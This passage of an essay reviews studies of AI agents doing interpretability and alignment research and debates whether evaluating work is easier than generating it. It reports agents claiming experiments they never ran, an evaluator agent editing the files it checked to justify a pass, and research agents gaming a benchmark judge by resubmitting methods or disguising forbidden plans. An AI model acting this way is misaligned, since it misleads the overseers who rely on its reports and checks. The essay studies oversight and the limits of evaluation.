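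The researchers tell their agent, HyVE, which parts belong to the circuit. It inspects each part, proposes what the part does, tests the proposal by changing activations, and tries again if the test fails, up to three times. It then assigns each part one of five general roles, describes it in words, and works out the whole circuit's task.

| Model running HyVE | Correct roles | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code runs without errors |
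| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores for roles make the agents look better than they are. Of the 163 parts, 72 have the same role, so an agent that gave that answer every time would score 44 per cent. The descriptions are a better test. An agent would score 0.5 if all its descriptions were partly correct, and the best models scored only slightly higher.

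Khan and colleagues examined 17 parts in detail to find where the agents went wrong. The three stronger models' hypotheses almost always followed from their observations, averaging a rating of 1.94 out of 2. Their plans for testing the hypotheses were weaker, with averages from 1.24 to 1.71. One agent proposed that a part detects spam by combining information from earlier words, then planned an experiment that didn't test whether the part combined that information. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but almost half of its code failed, often because of ordinary programming mistakes.

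Testing improved the answers less than one might expect, because an agent's first guess is often right. Without the testing stage, Gemini's share of correct tasks fell from 83 to 69 per cent, but GPT-5.4's fell only from 63 to 60. This makes it hard to tell from the final answer whether an agent has any evidence for it. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, identified as many of 31 tasks as HyVE did when both used the same model. But it changed the network to test its explanation in only 15 cases, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

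Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a natural circuit, made up of ten parts of Llama-3-8B that add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight parts correctly and two partly correctly, and GPT-5.4 got six right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the artificial circuits, got one right and seven wrong. It tended to describe a part as necessary for producing the answer if the part's output pointed to the answer. Ten parts are a small sample, but the result suggests that an agent's score on artificial networks may not predict how well it describes natural ones.

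### Reports of experiments that nobody ran

Most people will read an agent's report and never look at its code, which is risky. Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) compared the two in *MechEvalAgent* and found that agents claimed ablation studies that their code didn't contain, or reported "causal validation" after checks that didn't test causation. In a talk on the same project, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) describes a "validation" that only looked up whether a part was on a list. He argues that the bottleneck has moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produce.

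*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an attempt to automate the review of interpretability research. The system reads a project's report, runs the code, and checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the results repeat, and whether they extend to new models or data. The paper tests it on 30 projects. Agents produced 20 of these, half of them repeats of published studies and half answers to open questions, and people wrote the other 10. Human reviewers found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers had missed.

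Some of the problems were serious. One agent reported that the evidence "strongly supports" its proposed circuit, but the circuit alone retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, so it slightly favoured the wrong answer. In another project, removing the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts. Another agent calculated a key statistic from the first 20 examples without saying so. People's projects also had gaps, and one repository lacked the code for two experiments that its paper reports.

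The full system, which could run the code, agreed with the human reviewers more than 80 per cent of the time, but agreement averaged only about 45 per cent for versions that could read only the report or could read the code without running it.

The count of 51 extra problems should be read with some caution, because a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs, which favours finding more problems. Some of the disputed items were also minor, such as repeated blocks of code. The human reviewers also co-wrote the paper, and only one reviewed each project. Bai and colleagues report that in early runs MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass. Stricter instructions mostly stopped this. But an evaluator that alters the evidence needs another evaluator to check it, and Tan said in his talk that the group didn't know how to build one.

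### One feature among 131,072

Searching a large dictionary for a particular feature is a narrower job, but automated interpretability needs agents to do it well. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing, and a 131,072-feature sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-9B. An agent writes texts with and without the concept, sees which features respond, and submits one feature. Each agent did all 20 tasks three times.

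The overall score averages three numbers. Rank compares how prominent the feature is on texts about the concept with how prominent an expert's chosen feature is. Selectivity measures how well the feature separates those texts from others, including confusing ones such as English texts about Portuguese. Steering measures how much the model's answers move towards the concept when researchers add the feature to the model's activations.

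| | Expert's features | Best agent on this measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) |
| Rank | 100 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Selectivity | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |

The agents were nearly as good as the expert at finding features that respond to the right texts, but their features had much less effect on what the model wrote.

They also misread their own measurements. In one run, Claude Opus 5 looked for a Portuguese feature by testing the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It submitted a feature even though its activation was higher on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). The same model did much better when looking for a cat feature. It found a candidate that responded to a sentence about a cat but even more strongly to "Copycat killer", realised that the feature was detecting the letters,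 and rejected it.

Part of the gap between agents and expert comes from how the benchmark keeps score. The expert's rank is 100 by definition, and for most tasks the researchers had used the evaluation texts to check the expert's features, while the agents never saw those texts. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's. It also stayed silent on an English passage about Portuguese that strongly activated the expert's feature. But Sol's feature was on average only about the 643rd most active on Portuguese texts, while the expert's was 13th, so its rank score was

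100 × (2 × 13) / (643 + 13) ≈ 4

Its overall score was therefore 64, compared with 95 for the expert. The expert's feature is the better choice for finding the most prominent feature for Portuguese, though Sol's might be better as a clean detector.

### Testing an explanation by changing the prompt

CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) works without an expert. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a good explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict what the model will do when the input changes.

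CHIVE first runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It then writes a yes-or-no question that another model uses to count how often the behaviour occurs. An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and counts again. It repeats this 5 to 15 times with different edits to look for the cause, then writes an explanation. A judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation. The whole investigation costs one or two dollars.

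For example, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain some animation code with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than its first input, then adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the misleading names.

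The written explanations are often convincing, but Karvonen and colleagues expect many to be partly wrong, so they use the measured results of the edits as the answer key instead. Each result becomes a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was no more than 15. Renaming the inputs changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are also plausible, because they come from edits the agent thought worth trying.

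Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools help a model judge these claims. In the basic condition, Claude Opus 4.8 saw only the conversation and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also examine Gemma's activations up to five times, using an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The scores below are the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

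| Model making the predictions | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the models, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. They didn't help with a second subject model, Qwen3-8B, either. Allowing more tool calls made no difference, and neither did having another Claude model improve the prompts overnight.

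The tools changed Opus's verdict on roughly a tenth of the claims, sometimes for the better. For example, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated that idea at every token of the explanation and never mentioned decompiling. Opus correctly inferred that Gemma would make the same mistake if the surrounding decompiled code were removed.

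In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Opus had predicted correctly when it saw only the conversation.

The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 3.

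### What CHIVE says about interpretability

The result is evidence against using three activation-reading tools to work out causes. It provides little evidence about ablation, patching or steering, which Karvonen and colleagues had to exclude because changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment whose outcome Opus is supposed to predict. CHIVE also didn't test tools that trace circuits through the weights. The causal links may be missing from the activations, or current tools may fail to find them there.

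The choice of behaviours also matters, because CHIVE selects ones with a clear cause in the prompt, which Opus can read. The same kinds of tool had done well on models trained to hide a secret word, where the activations contain something that the text doesn't. Nobody knows how much room for improvement there was, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

Anthropic uses such tools when it assesses its own models before release, for example to judge whether a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission check. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues write that such a claim is reassuring only if thinking otherwise would have changed the model's behavior. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence", and note that most of the published case studies don't compare the tool with reading the transcript.

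Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the tools help people come up with explanations. The natural language autoencoder had helped researchers explain why an early Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian. When they described that behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and asked for five possible causes, it put the right one first in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 did so in three of ten. They already knew the cause when they wrote the description, which may have helped, and a list of five guesses doesn't show which is right. Still, someone would probably have thought of the right explanation without the tool.

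Training a model to explain itself is another option. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on CHIVE's results to predict how edits would change their own answers, and the models became about as accurate as Opus 4.8. But a different model trained on the same data did just as well, so there was no sign that a model has special access to its own workings. Training on written explanations worked less well. The resulting explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

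### What better agents would fix

Better agents should make fewer coding mistakes, design better tests and read their measurements correctly. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, the agents' ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking on a general index of AI ability, so progress in general ability will probably help here too. A laboratory could prevent some of the failures even with current models, by rejecting any explanation that lacks a recorded intervention and having a separate program run the code and compare its output with the report.

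More capable agents won't settle what the right answer is when researchers can't establish it independently. A stronger agent could measure the "previous-token" head more thoroughly, but people would still have to decide whether that name is appropriate for a head that fits it 42 per cent of the time. Stronger models may also remember more of the published literature, which would make repeating known results an even poorer test. A system that produces explanations might also mislead the people who rely on it.

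Prompt edits provide ground truth only for behaviours that are common enough to measure. CHIVE investigates a behaviour only if it occurs in at least 30 per cent of a model's answers to a prompt, because 30 samples can't reliably measure anything much rarer. Measuring very rare failures, which random testing is likely to miss, would take far more samples for every edit.

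## Whether evaluation is easier than generation

Premise 4 is that checking a description of a network is easier than producing the behaviour the description explains. This is one case of the general claim that judging an answer takes less effort than producing one. For example, most diners can tell that a soup is too salty, though few could have cooked it. If the claim holds widely enough, people can give difficult work to AI systems and only judge the results.

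The claim is that evaluation takes less effort than generation. Both can be defined using a criterion *R*(*x*, *y*) that is true when *y* is a good answer to the question *x*. Generation means finding a *y* that satisfies *R*, given only *x*. Evaluation means deciding whether *R* is true, given both *x* and *y*.

People who say that evaluation is easier than generation may mean that this holds always, usually, or for the tasks that matter. "Always" is false, because you can sign your name more easily than a bank clerk can tell whether a signature is yours. "Usually" is plausible, but a safety argument can't rest on it, since the tasks that people most want to hand over could be among the exceptions. Premise 4 requires the claim to hold for particular tasks, and only evidence about those tasks can show that it does.

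In everyday cases, the judge and the producer have roughly similar abilities. A superhuman model is better at the task than the person judging its work, so evaluation has to be easier than generation by enough to make up for the gap in ability.

### Leike's case

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the best-known case in AI safety that evaluation is easier than generation. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), he proposed building an AI system to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. People could then evaluate the research instead of producing it. He repeated the argument in a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

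Most of Leike's evidence comes from ordinary life. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend far less time assessing an employee than the employee spends working, and Leike thinks firms would stop doing these assessments if they were worthless.

Academic research is his most relevant example. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours, and its four reviews together take about twelve. When separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77 per cent of the decisions to accept or reject. Some of this agreement would arise by chance. If each committee accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would agree 62.5 per cent of the time (¼ × ¼ + ¾ × ¾). On that assumption, the reviewers got about two-fifths of the way from chance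 to perfect agreement in about 1 per cent of the time it takes to write a paper. Their decisions are a useful but noisy signal, and two committees can agree because they both missed the same flaw.

Wentworth, another alignment researcher, draws the opposite lesson from shopping. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he writes that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, he would find it worse than it should be in some way he had never noticed. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have no reason to fix them. His favourite example, from *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, is a portable air conditioner that customers rated 4.7 out of 5. It has only one hose, so it cools itself with room air and blows that air out of the window, and warm outside air leaks in to replace it.

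The air conditioner example shows that evaluation can fail, but not that generation is easier. A buyer who overlooks the missing hose is unlikely to have designed a better machine. Still, the relative ease of evaluation may not be reassuring if the product is a method for controlling a dangerous AI system, where an unnoticed flaw could do far more harm.

Leike also argues that if evaluating alignment research were no easier than producing it, a human researcher who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone else. In the discussion of his earlier essay, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a commenter replied that the real danger is that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy and cryptography shows.

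### Christiano and the cost of learning to judge

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, made the even broader claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022) that practical experience of research and development shows that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that people could verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research.

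Christiano was more guarded in the discussion of Leike's essay. He said that in mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising a good result is far easier than producing one, even without a formal statement of what counts as good. In other fields, which depend on complicated judgements, he said the difference is small. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with some kinds of work much easier to evaluate than others.

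It is hard to decide which work to count as evaluation in such comparisons. Christiano thinks that recognising a good encryption system is clearly easier than inventing one. The commenter who worried about hidden flaws pointed him to AES, a widely used standard. Cryptographers spent decades discovering the kinds of attack that a good system must resist. Designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps a tenth of the effort, by the commenter's rough guess, and nobody can yet prove that AES is secure.

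Both views can be right, because a field only has to learn how to judge proposals once. After it has worked out its tests, it can evaluate each new proposal with little effort, but in a young field, working out the tests may be most of the job.

### What NP leaves open

Leike's list begins with formal problems, and these seem to be why many people are confident that evaluation is generally easier than generation. Suppose you have 60 whole numbers and want to know whether some of them add up to 1,000. There are 2⁶⁰ possible selections, about a billion billion. But if someone gives you a selection, you can check it with at most 59 additions.

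A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. In the example, the certificate is the selection of numbers. More exactly, there must be a checking program *V* such that the answer to *x* is "yes" if and only if *V* accepts *x* together with some certificate *c*. The length of *c* and the running time of *V* can grow no faster than a polynomial in *n*, the length of *x*, such as *n*², which rules out exponential growth such as 2ⁿ.

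The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly with no certificate. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Adolfi and colleagues studied one such problem, the search for a small circuit.

But this doesn't establish the general claim. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth points out that the definition of NP already requires answers to be easy to check. So P ≠ NP implies only that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy.

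The definition also guarantees a certificate only when the answer is "yes". If no selection of the 60 numbers adds up to 1,000, there may be no short way to show it. Similarly, an attacker can prove that a program has a security hole by demonstrating it, but there may be no short way to prove that the program has none. Safety decisions often depend on claims that no such flaw exists.

Many tasks have no formal criterion, so complexity theory doesn't apply to them. Wentworth gives the example of choosing the fridge that is best for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't write a program to check the choice, however much computing power he had, because he can't say precisely what his values are. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that one fridge was best, he still couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct.

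A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that evaluation should never need to be much harder than generation, because someone who can solve a problem can always check whether it has a solution by ignoring the proposed proof and solving the problem themselves. This argument is sound when the judge is as able as the generator, but it doesn't apply to a person judging a superhuman model, because that person can't solve the problem on their own.

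### Programs that halt

Wentworth also gives an example where generation is easier than evaluation. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. Evaluation requires deciding whether a given program halts, and no algorithm can do this for every program.

Alan Turing proved this by contradiction. Suppose a program *H* could always decide correctly whether a program halts. We could then write another program, *D*, that runs *H* on *D*'s own code and does the opposite of *H*'s output. If *H* outputs "halts", *D* runs forever, and if *H* outputs "runs forever", *D* halts. Either way *H* is wrong about *D*, so *H* can't exist.

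The usual reply is that nobody needs to judge every possible program. A commenter compares the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is very hard to verify that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough, but you can ask for a taller one. Similarly, if you ask for a program that halts and receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, you can send it back and ask for something simpler. A judge who may reject anything unclear has to evaluate only the answer received, and can insist that it be easy to check.

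Another example from the same discussion shows that the difficulty of evaluation depends on what comes with the answer. A semiprime is the product of two primes. You can generate one by multiplying two primes, such as 89 and 97, to get 8,633. Someone who sees only 8,633 has to search for its factors, and for numbers hundreds of digits long that search can take years. If the generator also provides the factors as a certificate, checking takes one multiplication and a quick test that both are prime, so generation is easier than evaluation here only when the generator withholds the certificate.

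Sending back unclear answers works if the judge can tell which answers are unclear, but an adversary would submit a program that looks as though it halts and doesn't. But the commenter who proposed the sand pile had looked at entries in a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, and found that laypeople could recognise the attack fairly quickly when shown where it was. So an AI assistant that points out flaws could be very useful even if people can't find them on their own.

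Someone else asked how this process would ever end. The assistant reports flaws and people fix them, one after another, until it reports no more. People then have to believe, without proof, that no flaws remain.

### When selection favours mistakes

Even a judge who makes few mistakes can accept a lot of bad work if good work is rare. Goodfire's judge, for example, is right 95 per cent of the time but would produce mostly false positives for a neuron that seldom fires. A judge who accepted one sound research proposal and rejected everything else would be far more useful. Leike likewise says that precision matters much more than recall, because a system that rejects good proposals can generate more.

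The problem gets worse if developers train the system to win the judge's approval. Training then strengthens sound reasoning, but also any bad habit the judge fails to notice. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it. A critic of Leike's plan wrote that evaluation is not easier than generation "when Goodhart is the main problem to begin with".

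One commenter illustrated the worry with invented numbers. Perhaps 2²⁰⁰ possible alignment proposals would look promising to a human reviewer, and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A promising proposal picked at random would then have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being right. The reply was that this argument applies equally to proposals that people write, and people do sometimes write good ones. Nobody picks proposals at random, so the chance of getting a good one depends on whether fooling the reviewer takes less work than solving the problem. Fooling the reviewer is probably easier in a quick review, but doing good work may soon become easier when well-informed critics spend a long time looking for flaws.

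Leike thinks it unlikely that people will be able to reject every bad proposal without help. He defends the weaker claim that people with AI assistance can evaluate proposals better than they can generate them.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment could go badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically flawed, because training on that judgement teaches a system to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

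Such mistakes may also differ from the ones humans make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model schemes against its developers and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model. A reviewer who would never make that mistake might not think to check for it. In most sciences, later experiments expose this kind of error. Alignment researchers may not get to run those experiments if the error leads a company to deploy a dangerous system.

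### Judging the work or judging its author

Reviewers of human research usually have some reason to believe that the author was trying to get the right answer, so they seldom rely on the paper alone. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls relying on such reasons process-focused evaluation, and he calls judging the work itself output-focused evaluation. A physics student who trusts a textbook, for example, has checked very few of its equations and relies mostly on knowing how physicists write textbooks.

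Evidence about the process is harder to get for AI systems than for people, so Carlsmith expects evaluation of AI work to rely more on its output. Output-focused evaluation can fail even when a system isn't scheming. The system may cheat in a way that earns a good score, for instance by bypassing the tests of its code, or reviewers may have no idea how to judge its output. Human experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

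Carlsmith ranks research by how hard it is to judge. The easiest kind aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Normal science, in which people make predictions and test them, comes next, and he thinks humanity has a good record of judging it. Conceptual research is the hardest because people can often test it only by thinking about it. He hopes AI systems can first do a great deal of empirical alignment research, including research on better ways to evaluate, and that this will help people automate conceptual research.

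His ranking may explain why the claim can seem stronger than it is. AI systems tend to improve fastest at tasks that are easy to judge, because developers can train them directly on an evaluation signal. The most impressive AI achievements will therefore come disproportionately from those tasks.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics is the clearest example of evaluation being easier than generation. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small program, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The time this takes depends on the length of the proof, whereas finding the proof may take any amount of time.

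Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The proof is about fourteen million lines long. A person reading a line every ten seconds, forty hours a week, would need almost nineteen years to read it, but it is short enough for a computer to check.

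Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a careful reader also checks what the finished proof assumes. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) cites such an audit of the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof relies only on three standard Lean axioms. Six separate kernels also accept it, so a bug in one of them is very unlikely to explain why it passed.

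Lean's kernel can establish that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Establishing the meaning was the hard part of reviewing OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the theory behind the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. *Calabi-Yau at 50* points out that nobody had yet defined a quantum field theory in Lean, so there was no agreed formal statement to prove.

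A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof. Early in November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that their job was to check that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was a little too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem is too weak in this way if, for example, a simpler theory would also satisfy it. The committee had to write stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

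In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues write that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", since a computer settles whether the proof is valid. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction is based. The proof checker Lean cannot check whether the theorem matches the announcement or whether earlier work is properly credited.

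People can keep this part of the work small. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), reviewers examined the definitions, hypotheses and conclusions separately from the proof, so they could judge the statements to be proved in Lean without reading an agent's proof. When they found a mistake in a shared statement, they reopened the reviews that depended on it.

Experts can also check that a proof is reliable without understanding it. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an AI-written proof that starts where one of his own papers stopped. He thinks he could perhaps check the calculations in an afternoon, but he still wouldn't know why anyone would have tried that approach.

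### When a benchmark does the judging

Most research doesn't have a proof checker, but some of it has benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents can find training methods that make small language models behave better. They chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure:

| Failure | What the model does |
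| --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Uses covert or harmful means to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that it has the information to know is false |
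| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, whose test questions the agent never saw. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

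closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the original model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed across the benchmarks. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third gets (0.5 × 0.5 × 0)^(1/3) = 0, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving on the easy benchmarks alone. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

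For each of the ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The methods also mostly worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

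Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't see their scores and try again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, which inflates it. If 150 methods all had a true score of 0.30 and measurement error typically moved each result by 0.03, the highest result would be about 0.38 even though no method was better than any other. The comparison is better evidence of how much it helps to check 150 attempts with an easy-to-run automatic judge than of whether agents have better ideas.

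The agents sometimes tried to exploit the judge. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated the benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these became a reported method, though Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They also found that improvements from optimising for a single benchmark didn't generalise, so agents could easily satisfy the benchmark without fixing the problem.

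*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the study's earlier blog version, states that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. The paper more cautiously calls the benchmarks "pre-specified". Some of them use a language model to grade the answers, and people had to decide that a given benchmark measures deception. As with the Yang–Mills theorem, people still have to judge whether the automatic check tests the right thing.

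### Weaker judges and stronger models

A more direct test of oversight is to let a weak model supervise a strong one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker model that makes mistakes. The standard measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak model's score, *s* is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's supervision, and *c* is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If *w* is 60 and *c* is 80, a PGR of 0.5 means that *s* is 70.

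Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports results for two small open models, with half a billion and four billion parameters. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, these PGRs would correspond to 64.6 and 79.4.

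So a strong model can learn to do much better than its teacher, at least on this task. But nobody can calculate the PGR without the correct answers, since *c* and the final scores both depend on them. The researchers had a reliable judge for comparing methods, even though the strong model's supervisor was weak. If no available judge can evaluate a task, researchers can't measure which method has worked, and would have to hope that one chosen on easier tasks still works.

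Chen and colleagues tested a case closer to the real situation, in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought Opus's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is encouraging, but the two models are close in ability, and the scores again came from an automated audit.

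Assistance from a model can also make people better judges. In an experiment Leike describes, people who saw a model's critiques of summaries found 50 per cent more flaws in the summaries than people who didn't. He notes that the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. To test whether assistance helps on harder tasks, he suggests taking a real answer, adding a subtle flaw, and showing people either the original or the altered version. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they can measure how often people find it with and without help, even when nobody could have graded the original answer.

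Leike hopes to extend this in levels. People judge the easiest tasks alone. An assistant trained on those tasks helps them judge harder ones, which they use to train a better assistant, and so on. A person who can't review a large program could still confirm a bug that an assistant points out. He says the weak point is knowing which level a task belongs to, because an assistant might recognise that a task is too hard for anyone to check and misbehave. More recently he told Transformer that alignment research is still "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. They arguably are in some areas of mathematics, but that is also where their work can be checked most reliably.

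### The conditions

Evaluation is reliably easier than generation if the task has a clear criterion, the answer comes with a short proof that the judge can check, and nobody is exploiting the judge's errors. An explanation of a network must meet the same conditions for evaluating it to be reliably easier than generating it.

The hard part of writing a criterion is capturing what people want. "The model scores well on this deception benchmark" is a clear criterion, but a model can satisfy it and still deceive people. A month of expert work on a definition, as with Yang–Mills, may be little work compared with the proof, but those experts could check their definition against a mature theory.

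A certificate only has to be short enough for its checker, so a trustworthy program can check one that is too long for a person. Where no certificate exists, an experiment can sometimes be used instead. People who can't follow a program's code can run it and see what it does. Leike doubts that this is possible when the code might be dangerous to run. He suggests that rewriting the program from scratch may then be easier than finding a flaw that someone has hidden in it.

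The third condition depends on how hard anyone is searching for the judge's mistakes. A reviewer who misses one flaw in ten may do well with honest authors but badly with a system trained on a million of that reviewer's verdicts. Developers can hold back some tests from training, limit the number of attempts, and use several judges. If three judges each miss a given flaw one time in ten, all three will miss it one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but still one time in ten if they always miss it together. Bowkis and colleagues think AI judges are especially likely to share errors, because they often have the same weights, training data and training methods.

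## Checking an explanation of a model more capable than the checker

Premise 4 helps only if checking an explanation is easy enough for a person or a system the person has good reason to trust.

Suppose a chess program gives up its queen and an agent explains why. The explanation is that one neuron fires when the black king is exposed, another fires when Black has pushed a certain pawn, and together they raised the sacrifice's score above every other move's. Checking this explanation involves three separate tasks.

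### Truth, sufficiency and completeness

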